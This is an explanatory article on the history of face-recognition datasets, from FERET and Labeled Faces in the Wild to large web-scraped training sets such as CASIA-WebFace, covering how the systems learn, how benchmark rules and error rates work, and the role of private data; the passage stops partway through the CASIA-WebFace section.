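# Face-recognition datasets from Labeled Faces in the Wild to VGGFace2: growth, representation and consent

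## Photographs, identities and how a system learns faces

A face-recognition dataset is a collection of face photographs with a record of which ones show the same person. Engineers use these datasets to train and test recognition systems. For decades the datasets stayed small because someone had to invite each person and take the pictures. From 2007 researchers increasingly gathered photographs from the web instead, and over the next eleven years the best-known public datasets grew from about 13,000 images to several million. Raji and Fried (2021), in *About Face*, counted 133 datasets from 1976 to 2019. Together these contain 145 million images of 17.7 million people, 14.4 million of whom are in a single US government test set.

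Each person in a dataset is called an identity, and each photograph has a label that links it to one identity. The label is often a number. Some datasets also record age, ethnicity, the angle of the head or the date of the photograph.

A collection can serve as a training set, the photographs a system learns from, or as a benchmark, a fixed set of photographs with fixed scoring rules that lets laboratories compare results. It can also supply distractors, photographs of people nobody is looking for, which testers mix into a search to make it harder. A training set needs several photographs of each person, correctly grouped, and a benchmark needs labels good enough to mark an answer right or wrong. Distractors need hardly any labelling, because they only have to show people other than the search targets. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues (2015) assembled a million distractor photographs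 for *The MegaFace Benchmark* and accepted that a few people might appear twice.

### From photographs to an embedding

Since about 2014 the leading systems have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A face network turns a cropped photograph into a list of numbers called a face embedding. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes a system of the same name, built at Google, whose embeddings have 128 numbers. No single number represents the width of a nose or the distance between the eyes. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) points out that the embedding blends every visible cue, including scars, expression and age, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which cue led to a match.

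The first embeddings are useless because training starts from arbitrary weights. The usual way to improve them is to train the system to pick out the identity in a training photograph from all the identities in the training set. Each identity has a reference list of numbers as long as the embedding. The software multiplies the photograph's embedding by each reference list, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for that identity. It then raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total to get each identity's share. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the correct identity's share, so it is near zero when that share is near 100 per cent. The software then shifts all the weights and reference lists slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with more photographs.

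In an invented example, the training set has three people, Ana, Ben and Carla, and each embedding has only two numbers. The reference lists are (2, 0) for Ana, (0, 2) for Ben and (−2, 0) for Carla. The network turns a photograph of Ana into the embedding (1, 0.5).

- Its scores are 2 for Ana, 1 for Ben and −2 for Carla. The powers of *e* are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.14, which gives Ana 72 per cent of the total and a loss of 0.33.
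- Some rounds of adjustment later, the same photograph comes out as (1.4, 0.1). If the reference lists have stayed put, the scores are now 2.8, 0.2 and −2.8. Ana's share is 93 per cent and the loss is 0.08.

These small shifts, repeated over thousands of people and many photographs of each, move one person's embeddings closer together and different people's embeddings further apart. For this to happen, the network must learn to discount what differs between two pictures of Ana, such as the light or the turn of her head, and respond to what stays the same. After training, engineers discard the reference lists, which only help recognise Ana, Ben and Carla, and keep the network, which can compute an embedding for any face.

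The sorting task does not guarantee that those embeddings will work for people outside the training set. Schroff and colleagues objected that engineers who train this way can only hope that the result carries over to new faces. They instead trained FaceNet on triplets, each with two photographs of one person and one of somebody else. The loss is zero only if the squared distance from the first photograph's embedding to its match is at least 0.2 smaller than its squared distance to the other person's embedding. Later researchers mostly went back to sorting but made the task stricter. CosFace, for example, subtracts a fixed amount from the right identity's score during training, so that a narrow lead over the other identities still produces a substantial loss. According to Kim and colleagues, variants of this kind now give the best results, with triplet-like methods as a useful supplement.

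Computer scientists often call the embedding, which a network computes from one photograph, a "representation" of the face. In arguments about who is in a dataset, "representation" means the share of its people, or of its photographs, that belongs to each sex, age or ethnic group, which anyone with the right labels could count. Whether this share affects the quality of the embeddings is a question for experiment, and using one word for both makes it easy to assume the answer. The terms "face embedding" and "demographic composition" avoid the ambiguity.

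### The threshold and its errors

Face-recognition systems have two main tasks. Verification means deciding whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone checks whether the person unlocking it is its owner. Identification means finding which person in a stored collection a photograph shows, if any. Researchers call the stored collection the gallery and the new photograph the probe. In some tests every probe has a match in the gallery, so the system only has to rank the candidates. An airport watchlist is harder because most of the people who walk past are not on it, so the system must be able to return no match.

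Both jobs are done by comparing embeddings. Suppose the network from the example is given photographs of two new people, Dina and Emil, and the software rescales every embedding to length 1, as is common. Two photographs of Dina have the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and one of Emil has (−0.6, 0.8). Multiplying and adding as before gives a similarity of 0.96 between the two pictures of Dina, 0.28 between Emil and the first picture of Dina, and 0 between Emil and the second. If the developer has set a threshold of 0.5, the system accepts the first pair as a match and rejects the other two. All three decisions are correct, although neither Dina nor Emil was in the training set.

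Some systems measure distance instead of similarity, so a small number means a match. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the similarity, so it ranges from 0 to 4. Schroff and colleagues illustrate FaceNet with a few face pairs in varied poses and lighting. A squared-distance threshold of 1.1, equivalent to a similarity of 0.45, correctly classifies all of these pairs.

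With more pairs, no threshold is perfect, because some people resemble each other and some photographs of the same person look little alike. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that a system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that it wrongly rejects. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. The figures below, again invented, are for a test with 1,000 same-person pairs and 100,000 different-person pairs.

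| Threshold | Same-person pairs rejected | False non-match rate | Different-person pairs accepted | False match rate | False matches expected in a gallery of 10,000 strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 1% | 500 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2% | 100 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 6% | 10 | 0.01% | 1 |

Patrick Grother, who runs face-recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told GCN (2018) that a single percentage cannot describe a system's accuracy and that both error rates are essential. In the invented test, a system that rejected every pair would get 100,000 of the 101,000 comparisons right, or 99 per cent, but would never recognise anybody. Which error matters more depends on the use. On a phone, a false non-match locks the owner out and a false match lets a thief in.

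The last column of the table shows why distractors are needed. At a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, searching a gallery of ten strangers will rarely produce a false match, but searching a gallery of a million would produce about a thousand for each probe. A system can therefore do very well on a small benchmark and fail in a large search. The best systems now cope with very large galleries, at least when the photographs are good. Kim and colleagues cite a NIST test that matched border photographs against visa photographs, in which the system failed to find the right person in 0.13 per cent of searches of a gallery of 12.4 million.

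If the same people appear in the training set and the benchmark, a high score may reflect familiarity with those faces. For one of their tests, Schroff and colleagues set aside about a million images of people who were not in the training set.

### Photography sessions and the FERET database

Woodrow Bledsoe made the first attempt at face recognition by computer in 1964, with a book of mugshots and money from an undisclosed intelligence agency. His method relied on measured distances between facial features, and he could process about 40 pictures an hour. Data remained scarce for the next thirty years. Raji and Fried describe how researchers had to hire models and photographers, arrange the lighting and mark facial landmarks by hand. Most of the resulting collections covered fewer than 50 people, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*, an official history of the programme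 that changed this. Papers of the time usually reported accuracy above 95 per cent, but few laboratories used the same pictures, so nobody could tell whose system was better.

The US Department of Defense's Counterdrug Technology Development Program Office sponsored the Face Recognition Technology (FERET) programme, which began in 1993, to develop systems that could help security, intelligence and law-enforcement staff. Raji and Fried treat the $6.5 million budget as the cost of the dataset. According to NIST, a little over that sum funded the entire programme, which also paid for research contracts and evaluations, so the photographs themselves must have cost less.

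Harry Wechsler of George Mason University in Virginia directed the photography, working with Jonathon Phillips of the Army Research Laboratory. There were 15 sessions between August 1993 and July 1996, each lasting a day or two. *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results* (Phillips, Rauss and Der, 1996) describes a typical session. A photographer worked with two assistants in front of a roll of neutral-coloured paper. One assistant briefed the volunteers and collected their signed release forms, and the other used marks on the wall to tell them which way to turn. Volunteers took off their glasses. The photographer began with a frontal picture, then took a series of side views, and usually finished with a second frontal picture with a different expression. Each set had 5 to 11 images. Some people came back months or years later for another set,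 which gave researchers their first chance to study how a year's change in appearance affects recognition.

The finished database had 14,126 images of 1,199 people, about twelve each. The file names contained the labels. The 1996 report gives the example 00346hr001c.931230, which means person 346, in right half profile, with glasses and a different hair length from before, photographed on 30 December 1993. One of the zeros in the middle marks the picture as not releasable for publication. The code does not include sex or ethnicity. Some people asked about the mix of ages, races and sexes, and Phillips and colleagues replied that the key issue at that stage was how algorithms performed on a large number of individuals.

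FERET's organisers gave researchers one part of the database for development and kept the rest for testing. *The FERET database and evaluation procedure for face-recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Wechsler and colleagues, 1998) explains that the two parts had to be similar because an algorithm is only as good as the images its developers had to work with, so a collection of 50 people would not prepare it for a test on 1,000. For the tests of August 1994, officials took the photographs to each laboratory on tape and removed the data afterwards. The files were given random numbers so that no program could match them by name. The officials had also reversed the contrast of the clothing in some pictures to check whether any algorithm was recognising people by their clothes. In the main test, with a gallery of 317 people, the system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ranked the right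 person first for 80 per cent of the probes and in the top ten for 87 per cent.

At first, only researchers in the United States could apply for the images, because of legal questions about people's rights to images of their own faces. The army laboratory decided case by case, and by May 1996 more than 50 researchers had copies. NIST later took over distribution. Its *Color FERET Database Release Agreement* bars recipients from passing the images on, even to another unit of their own university, and from printing more than 15 at a time in a publication.

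Paglen Studio's *It Began as a Military Experiment* presents ten FERET portraits that the artist Trevor Paglen retouched and overlaid with the points an algorithm had located on each face. In *These were the 'Adams and Eves' of facial recognition technology*, Palumbo (2026) reported for CNN that the series would be in a retrospective in Cincinnati that October. She described the source as pictures of thousands of government employees, but FERET has only 1,199 people. Paglen Studio adds that most of them worked at a military base in Maryland. This is hard to reconcile with the army's own report that most sessions took place at George Mason University, at least until the end of 1994.

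Photographing those 1,199 people had taken three years of sessions. Labeled Faces in the Wild, released in 2007, used news photographs of about 5,000 people.

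## Labeled Faces in the Wild and the idea of natural variation

Labeled Faces in the Wild contains 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, all from news articles on the web. A group based at the University of Massachusetts Amherst released it in October 2007 to test how well face-recognition systems can tell whether two photographs show the same person when nobody has controlled the pose, the light or the background. The FERET dataset had slightly more images but only about a fifth as many people, all of whom had posed for its photographers.

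By then controlled collections had become a poor guide to how systems would perform in use. *Names and Faces in the News* (Berg, Berg and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that the accuracy figures in research papers did not match experience with installed systems, and suggested that laboratory pictures lacked something important. *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues, 2016), a survey of research on the dataset, gives two explanations. Researchers had studied lighting, pose and covered faces separately, and their solutions did not always combine. A method for partly covered faces might need the two pictures being compared to line up exactly, and so fail when the head also turned. Work on a few fixed conditions was also poor preparation for arbitrary ones, since a method that handled five set poses might fail on the poses in between.

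### Names from captions

The photographs came from a project at the University of California, Berkeley, where Tamara Berg, David Forsyth and others had collected about half a million captioned pictures from Yahoo News over roughly two years. They wanted a large set of labelled faces without having to label them by hand. A caption makes identifying a face much easier than in ordinary face recognition because it leaves few candidates. If it names two people, a face in the picture must belong to one of them or to someone it doesn't name. Edwards, White and Forsyth had already found in *Words and Pictures in the News* (2003) that simple grammar could reliably pick out some of the people in a news picture.

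Berg, Berg and colleagues explain the method in *Who's in the Picture?* (2004). A face detector found 44,773 large, clear faces. The software rotated and scaled each one to put the eyes, nose and mouth in standard positions. It discarded faces that it could not align or whose captions contained no names, which left 30,281. It then made an initial assignment of names to faces and refined it in rounds. In each round, it used the current assignment to estimate what each named person looked like and which positions in a caption usually belong to somebody in the picture. It used these estimates to score each possible way of pairing the faces and names in every picture, and kept the most probable. Some faces and names could remain unmatched.

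One caption describes the tennis player Jennifer Capriati returning the ball to Julia Vakulenko. Using faces alone, the program picked Vakulenko. When it also used the caption's wording, it switched to Capriati, whose name comes near the start and is followed by a present-tense verb. The wording also helped it stop mistaking "U.S. Open" and "CEO Summit" for people.

To measure the program's accuracy, the Berkeley group named 1,000 randomly chosen faces by hand. The program had labelled 77 per cent of them correctly, compared with 67 per cent when it ignored the wording. Nearly a quarter of the labels were still wrong, far too many for a benchmark. With an earlier version of the method, Berg and colleagues cut the errors from 26 to about 5 per cent by discarding doubtful faces, but this shrank the collection from 19,355 faces to 4,545.

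Other laboratories wanted to use the pictures, but the collection, informally known as Faces in the Wild, was full of duplicates and wrong names, so each group cleaned part of it for itself. Berg, Berg and colleagues, in *Names and Faces*, mention one group that kept only the 23 people with the most pictures, and another that spent a couple of hours picking out just over a thousand correctly labelled faces. Results on these different selections were hard to compare.

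### Building the dataset

*Labeled Faces in the Wild* (2007), the report that accompanied the dataset, describes how Huang, Ramesh and colleagues went back to the raw Berkeley pictures and labelled the faces again by hand. They first ran a free version of the Viola-Jones face detector on every picture. This detector, described in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004), moves a square window across the picture at many sizes and tests the contents in a series of quick stages, which compare the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. It rejects a window as soon as the window fails a stage. In the original version, the first of 38 stages takes only two measurements but rejects about half of the windows that contain no face.

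A person then checked each detection and deleted anything that was not a face. Removing duplicates took more effort, because the same news photograph often appeared several times, slightly recropped, resized or compressed, and a program that looked for identical pixels would have missed many copies. The team counted two images as duplicates if they judged that both came from the same original photograph. They kept pictures that different photographers had taken of a celebrity at almost the same moment, so some pairs in the dataset are very similar.

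The captions helped the team name the faces, but they could be wrong or inconsistent. "Bob McNamara" and "Robert McNamara" were the same man, for example, so the team tried to file each person under the most common form of their name. They left out any face they could not name from the caption or general knowledge. Some mistakes remained, such as two men called Jim O'Brien being labelled as one person. The dataset's website, *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home*, lists known errors, which the organisers have left uncorrected so that new results remain comparable with old ones.

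Finally, software enlarged the detector's box 2.2 times in each direction to include the whole head, which also brought in some clothing and background. It then filled any part of the box beyond the photograph's edge with black and scaled the result to 250 by 250 pixels.

Most people in the dataset appear only once. The table condenses the counts in *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (2008), a shorter workshop paper by Huang, Mattar and colleagues.

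| Photographs per person | People | Share of people | Photographs | Share of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,069 | 70.8% | 4,069 | 30.7% |
| 2 to 5 | 1,369 | 23.8% | 3,739 | 28.3% |
| 6 to 20 | 254 | 4.4% | 2,502 | 18.9% |
| 21 to 80 | 52 | 0.9% | 1,783 | 13.5% |
| More than 80 | 5 | 0.1% | 1,140 | 8.6% |

George W. Bush, then US president, has the most photographs, with 530. Of the 5,749 people in the dataset, 1,680 have two or more photographs. The website gives the 1,680 figure in its introduction but the total much further down, so a hurried reader can easily mistake 1,680 for the total.

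### The pair test

The main test is verification, which the early papers call "pair matching"; they use "face verification" for searching a gallery. Nobody in the test pairs appears in the corresponding training pairs, so a system has to learn to tell whether two pictures of unfamiliar faces show the same person. It must also judge each pair without using the other test photographs.

The organisers randomly divided the 5,749 people into ten sets and drew 300 same-person pairs and 300 different-person pairs from each, 6,000 in all. For a same-person pair, software picked someone with at least two photographs, then picked two of that person's photographs. Everyone eligible was equally likely to be picked. If every possible pair had been equally likely instead, Bush would have dominated the test, because his 530 photographs can form 140,185 pairs. For a different-person pair, the software picked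 two people and one photograph of each. The 4,069 people with a single photograph can therefore appear only in different-person pairs.

A laboratory trains its system on nine of the sets and tests it on the tenth. It then starts afresh with another set held back, and carries on until each set has served once as the test. These ten rounds are known as folds. The threshold for accepting a match must come from data other than the fold under test. If *p*₁ to *p*₁₀ are the percentages of correct answers in the ten folds, the laboratory reports their mean, *μ*, and the standard error, *SE*, which indicates how precise the mean is:

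*μ* = (*p*₁ + … + *p*₁₀) / 10

*σ* = √[((*p*₁ − *μ*)² + … + (*p*₁₀ − *μ*)²) / 9]

*SE* = *σ* / √10

Suppose a system scores 72, 74, 73, 71, 75, 73, 72, 74, 73 and 73 per cent. The mean is 73, and the squared differences from it add up to 12. Dividing by 9 and taking the square root gives a *σ* of 1.15, and dividing that by √10 gives a standard error of 0.37. Huang and colleagues warned that the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger because the training sets overlap, with any two folds sharing eight of their nine training subsets.

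The first scores were low. Guessing would get 50 per cent, and Eigenfaces, a 1991 method that describes a face by how it differs from an average one, scored 60.02 per cent with a standard error of 0.79. The best method that Huang and colleagues tried, by Eric Nowak and Frédéric Jurie, scored 72.45 ± 0.40 per cent on the original images and 73.33 ± 0.60 per cent on a version in which software had lined up the faces. Because those two ranges overlap, Huang and colleagues did not treat the difference as statistically significant.

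The rules also covered the use of names in training. Suppose one training pair consists of Bush's 10th and 12th photographs, and another of his 42nd and 50th. Anyone who knows that both pairs show Bush can combine them into four more. The "image-restricted" rule forbade this, allowing laboratories to use only the information about whether each given pair matched. Under the "unrestricted" rule, they could use the names to make as many training pairs as they liked. Laboratories had to state which rule they had followed, and in 2014 the organisers added categories for training data from outside the dataset.

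FERET's organisers had kept their test photographs away from researchers. Huang and colleagues agreed that this was the best protection against tuning a system to the test, but for practical reasons they published everything. They asked laboratories to experiment on a separate selection of 3,200 pairs and save the ten sets for a final measurement, ideally made only once. They relied on the laboratories' good conduct to prevent repeated use of the final test, and some photographs appear in both selections.

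*Labeled Faces in the Wild Home* lists seven pairs that are labeled as the same person but show two people, so a system that judged all 6,000 pairs correctly would score 99.88 per cent. Learned-Miller and colleagues acknowledge that many different-person pairs are easy, because two people chosen at random often look nothing alike. A later variant, Fine-grained LFW, replaced the 3,000 different-person pairs with pairs of people who look similar.

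### What "in the wild" means

A photograph is in the wild if someone took it for another purpose and the makers of a dataset collected it afterwards. Such photographs do not necessarily vary much. School portraits collected from the web would qualify even if every child sat in front of the same backdrop. Photographs taken for a dataset can also vary without being in the wild. For the Face Recognition Grand Challenge, a US programme of the mid-2000s, photographers took pictures for the dataset in hallways and outdoors without controlling the light. Each person in the outdoor set posed once with a smile and once without. The early papers use "in the wild" and "unconstrained" both for pictures that already existed and for pictures that vary as much as everyday life does.

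Huang and colleagues had a good argument for using found photographs. A studio could produce varied pictures, but the work would be enormous and nobody would know what proportions to aim for, such as how many people should wear sunglasses or have beards, or how many backgrounds should contain boats, deserts or basketball courts. They proposed taking the proportions from an existing source instead. The Berkeley group had reasoned similarly, and Berg and colleagues also valued the uneven numbers of pictures per person. Bush appeared constantly in the news, whereas a Dr Nikola appeared only for showing the press a fork that surgeons had removed from a patient. Berg and colleagues expected airport cameras to record a similar pattern, with the same staff every day and most passengers only rarely.

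Huang and colleagues conceded that no single distribution of faces is natural for every use, which weakens the argument considerably. Researchers who take photographs from the news don't have to choose the proportion of faces with beards, but that proportion then depends on picture editors, who select photographs for other reasons. The resulting distribution suits software for sorting news pictures, but for an airport gate it is as arbitrary as one chosen in a studio. The stronger case for found photographs is that pose, light, expression and background all change at once, in combinations that nobody would have thought to plan. An athlete may appear mid-match in one picture and at a press conference in the next.

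When variation is uncontrolled, however, it is hard to tell what makes a picture easy or difficult. Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, challenged the use of "natural" photographs to measure progress in object recognition. They found that a deliberately simple model, which should have done badly at the real task, outperformed leading systems.

News photographs contain clues to identity besides the face. Learned-Miller and colleagues describe an experiment by Neeraj Kumar and others in which people judged 99.2 per cent of the pairs correctly. They got 97.5 per cent right when they saw only a close crop of the face, and 94.3 per cent when the face was removed, leaving only hair, body and background. Many of the people in the pictures are celebrities, whom the participants may have recognised from their hair or build. But matching clothes or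 backdrops could also have helped them, and software can exploit those too, as FERET's officials had suspected.

### What the news and the detector left out

To enter the dataset, a person had to appear in a news photograph within a period of about two years and be either named in the caption or familiar to the team. This excluded unidentified bystanders. The captions that the Berkeley group reproduced date from 2002 and 2003 and mostly concern politicians, athletes and film stars.

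The detector removed more. Viola and Jones had trained theirs on upright faces looking towards the camera. They informally estimated that it became unreliable when a head tilted sideways by more than about 15 degrees or turned towards profile by more than about 45. It usually failed when the eyes were covered, though a covered mouth mattered less, and harsh light from behind sometimes caused it to fail. The dataset's makers used a different version, so these limits are only a rough guide. According to Learned-Miller and colleagues, most faces in the finished dataset are within 20 degrees of frontal. Huang and colleagues also noted that few pictures have very dim or extreme lighting. Both filters probably contributed to that, since newspapers have little use for pictures in which the face isn't visible.

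*Labeled Faces in the Wild Home* describes detection by Viola-Jones as the "only constraint" on the faces. This omits the requirement that the team could name them, and it understates the detector's effect. In *Pushing the Frontiers of Unconstrained Face Detection and Recognition*, Klare, Klein and colleagues (2015) argued that datasets of this kind were "not fully unconstrained". High scores showed that systems could recognise faces that an ordinary detector finds, but not how accurate they were on other faces. For their own dataset, IARPA Janus Benchmark A, they paid online workers to draw a box around every face, with at least five workers per image, so that profiles and partly hidden faces could be included. This required about 1.5 million annotations for 5,712 images and 2,085 videos of only 500 people.

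Huang and colleagues chose automatic detection deliberately. In a working system, a detector finds the faces and passes them on for recognition, and any faces it misses never reach that stage. A method that does well on Labeled Faces in the Wild should therefore also do well behind the same detector. This is a fair defence for a system that uses Viola-Jones, but a better detector will also pass on turned and badly lit faces, which the benchmark hardly tests.

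## How the benchmark and the training set came apart

Between 2007 and 2015, the best score on the Labeled Faces in the Wild pair test rose from about 73 per cent to 99.63 per cent. The benchmark's photographs stayed the same, and most of the later gains came from systems trained on other pictures. By 2015, the leading laboratories were training on collections 15 to 15,000 times the size of the benchmark and using the benchmark mainly for testing.

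Labeled Faces in the Wild never offered much training data. Each round of the test leaves about 12,000 photographs for training, and a network can learn little from the many people who appear only once. Early systems needed less data because most of their measurements were designed by hand, which left few parameters to adjust. DeepFace, Facebook's 2014 network, has more than 120 million. When Facebook's engineers tried to adjust its last layers using about 9,000 of the benchmark's training photographs, the network overfitted, learning quirks of those pictures that did not carry over to new ones. The engineers collected another 3 million photographs, 30 each of 100,000 people, and trained on those first.

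Other laboratories had already looked for more faces. Huang and colleagues note in their 2016 survey that the first system to pass 90 per cent, in 2011, was also one of the first to use a large amount of labelled data from outside the benchmark. Also in 2011, *Leveraging Billions of Faces to Overcome Performance Barriers in Unconstrained Face Recognition*, by Yaniv Taigman and Lior Wolf, reported 91.3 per cent for the company Face.com, which had gathered almost 31 billion faces of more than a billion people. The company's software also detected the benchmark's error in confusing two basketball coaches named Jim O'Brien. Taigman and Wolf both later worked on DeepFace.

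### The six categories of 2014

When the organisers wrote the 2007 rules, they assumed that entrants would train only on Labeled Faces in the Wild. They split the results into more categories as outside data appeared, but the early categories didn't cover all the forms it took. Even a program that lines up the eyes and mouth brings in outside data if its developers trained it on other faces. In 2014 Huang and colleagues replaced the old rules with six categories.

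| Category | Same/different labels on the benchmark's training pairs | Names of the people in its training photographs | Outside photographs | Names or same/different labels for outside photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | No | No | Yes | No |
| Image-restricted, no outside data | Yes | No | No | No |
| Unrestricted, no outside data | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Image-restricted, label-free outside data | Yes | No | Yes | No |
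| Unrestricted, label-free outside data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unrestricted, labeled outside data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Label-free" here means that entrants may use large numbers of outside photographs to study what faces look like in general, but nothing that reveals whether two of them show the same person. Huang and colleagues excluded even unlabelled video from these categories, because a program can follow a face from one frame to the next and so obtain two pictures of the same person.

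"Unrestricted with labeled outside data" lets entrants train on any number of named faces from outside the benchmark. As in every category, they must leave out the people in the test sets. The category has no image-restricted version, because banning extra pairs made from the benchmark's names would be pointless if entrants could bring in millions of named photographs from elsewhere.

Research papers often use "unsupervised" more loosely than the 2014 definition, which forbids learning from named faces. Facebook gave 95.92 per cent as DeepFace's unsupervised score because that version had not trained on the benchmark, but it had learned from millions of named faces.

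### Private collections and near-perfect scores

The highest scores came from the category that allowed labelled outside data, and most of that data was private. Facebook trained DeepFace on 4.4 million of its own photographs, which showed 4,030 people, each 800 to 1,200 times. Human labellers had named the faces, and Facebook estimated that about 3 per cent of such labels are typically wrong. The system uses a three-dimensional model of a head to turn each face to the front before the network processes it. The best single network scored 97.00 per cent, and a combination of several scored 97.35. That combination also used data from the extra 100,000 people, so the usual figure of 4.4 million photographs slightly understates what DeepFace was trained on.

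Google trained FaceNet on up to 200 million photographs of about 8 million people. It scored 98.87 per cent on the benchmark, and 99.63 per cent with an extra step to align the faces. The Chinese company Megvii came close with a plain ten-layer network. *Naive-Deep Face Recognition* (Zhou, Cao and Yin, 2015) reports that the company collected 5 million pictures of about 20,000 celebrities and trained its final system on the 10,000 people with the most pictures.

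| System | Training photographs | People | Score | Wrong answers on 6,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2013 | 99,773 | 2,995 | 95.17% | 290 |
| DeepFace (Facebook), 2014 | 4.4 million, plus 3 million | 4,030, plus 100,000 | 97.35% | 159 |
| DeepID (Chinese University of Hong Kong), 2014 | 202,599 | 10,177 | 97.45% | 153 |
| Megvii, 2015 | Up to 5 million | 10,000 | 99.50% | 30 |
| FaceNet (Google), 2015 | Up to 200 million | About 8 million | 99.63% | 22 |

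People who saw only a close crop of each face made the equivalent of about 148 mistakes. DeepFace did nearly as well, and the 2015 systems did far better. Those systems also had little room left to improve on the test. Seven of FaceNet's 22 wrong answers could be the benchmark's seven known labelling errors. Zhou and colleagues printed all 30 pairs that their own system got wrong and judged most of them hard even for a person. One pair includes Nicole Kidman as a brown-haired Virginia Woolf in *The Hours*, and they remark that a viewer would need to have seen the film to recognise her. They put the realistic ceiling at about 99.7 per cent, which is 18 wrong answers.

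The leading systems made so few errors that their ranking meant little. FaceNet beat Megvii by eight pairs, but the standard error of Megvii's score was 0.36 percentage points, or about 22 pairs.

Face recognition was far from solved. The standard Labeled Faces in the Wild test has only 3,000 different-person pairs, so at a false match rate of 0.1 per cent a system would wrongly accept three of them, too few to measure the rate reliably. A stricter test called BLUFR uses the same photographs to make about 47 million different-person pairs in each of its ten trials. In *Learning Face Representation from Scratch*, Yi, Lei and colleagues (2014) used BLUFR to test a network that had scored 97.73 per cent on the standard test. At a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, the network recognised 80.26 per cent of same-person pairs. In the watchlist part, it correctly identified only 28.9 per cent of the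 people on the list when the threshold allowed false alarms for 1 per cent of those not on it.

Zhou and colleagues also got disappointing results with photographs from a real identity check in China. With the threshold set to wrongly accept only one in 100,000 different-person pairs, their system recognised just 66 per cent of same-person pairs. Many of the failures were pairs showing someone at different ages, which were rare in the celebrity photographs. People could correctly judge 90 per cent of the cases that the system got wrong.

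### The argument for a public training set

University researchers could now enter a contest whose winners had data that nobody else could see. Yi and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made the fullest case for doing something about it. Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2015), in *Deep Face Recognition*, argued along the same lines from Oxford, observing that most recent advances had come from "internet giants". The argument runs roughly as follows:

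1. Accuracy now depends more on training data than on algorithms.
2. Only companies have enough data, and they do not share it.
3. When systems learn from different private data, outsiders can neither compare the methods fairly nor reproduce the results.

Conclusion: researchers should build a large training set and make it available to everyone.

Megvii's experiments are the best evidence that data mattered more than algorithms. Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on photographs of between 4,000 and 16,000 randomly chosen people, and its benchmark score rose linearly with the number of people. Four elaborate techniques from earlier papers added little once the training set was large, though scores were already so close to the maximum that no technique could have raised them much. The number of photographs per person also mattered. When Zhou and colleagues added people in order of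 how many photographs they had, most-photographed first, accuracy peaked at 10,000 people and then fell slightly as they added people with only a few photographs each.

Facebook's results fit the slogan less well. Training on a tenth of the photographs raised DeepFace's error rate on unseen Facebook pictures from 8.7 to 20.7 per cent, but the way the system prepared each face also made a very large difference. With no alignment, it scored 87.9 per cent on Labeled Faces in the Wild, getting 726 answers wrong. Turning the faces to the front with the three-dimensional model cut the errors to about 245 without any extra photographs. A more defensible version of the slogan is that a large network needs a great deal of data before its design can improve the results.

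The obstacle was that university researchers, as well as companies, kept their large, well-labelled collections private. A group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong had collected celebrity photographs from the web, and its DeepID system slightly outscored DeepFace with less than a twentieth as many pictures. A later version, DeepID2, combined 25 networks and reached 98.97 per cent. Yi and colleagues listed the university's collection, CelebFaces, as private alongside Facebook's.

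The alternatives were poor. Microsoft had released measurements computed from its photographs but not the photographs themselves, so nobody could use the release to train a network from scratch. CACD, a public collection made to study ageing, had 163,446 pictures of 2,000 celebrities, but its makers had checked the labels for only 200 of those celebrities. Yi and colleagues thought Facebook might never release its data because of its users' privacy.

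Google's advantage in numbers lasted for years. *WebFace260M* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) described a research dataset with 260 million faces of 4 million people, still only about half as many people as Google had used in 2015.

The argument is strongest on comparing and reproducing results. Huang and colleagues write in their survey that one question "plagues" papers based on huge private datasets: how much of the performance comes from a better method, and how much from the training data? Private data also prevents outsiders from checking that the training set obeys the ban on test subjects. Facebook looked for overlaps by comparing names and Megvii removed the benchmark's people by hand, but others had to trust that they had done so.

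The benchmark already had a partial remedy in its categories without outside data, where everyone trains on the same pictures. Huang and colleagues argue that these categories show which methods learn most from limited data, and that such methods may be useful where nobody has millions of labelled images. But the method that works best with 12,000 photographs may not be the best with a million, and Megvii's experience with the older techniques suggests that it often isn't. Only a large shared training set could show which method is best at that scale. Even then, results would be comparable only if laboratories chose to train on that set alone, which the rules did not require.

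### CASIA-WebFace

Yi and colleagues released CASIA-WebFace in 2014 to researchers who applied for it. They took the people and the pictures from IMDb, the online film database, where each celebrity has a page with a main photo and usually a gallery. Tags under each gallery picture name people who appear in it, which narrows down who a face could be, much as captions had for the Berkeley news photographs ten years earlier.

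The group collected the names of people born between 1940 and 2014 and skipped anyone without a main photo. This left 38,423 people and 903,304 images, in which a detector found about 1.56 million faces. The image and face counts include repeats, because a group photograph can appear in several people's galleries. Some tags were also missing. For example, one picture from Ben Affleck's gallery shows three people but has only two tags.

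The group then assigned the faces to people in several steps:

- An existing recognition program computed a numerical description of every face.
- The main photo served as the first known example of each person. Gallery pictures with only one face in them supplied more.
- In the remaining pictures, the software matched faces to the tagged names according to how closely they resembled the known examples.
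- The software cropped each face and filed it in a folder for that person, and people went through the folders and deleted the mistakes.

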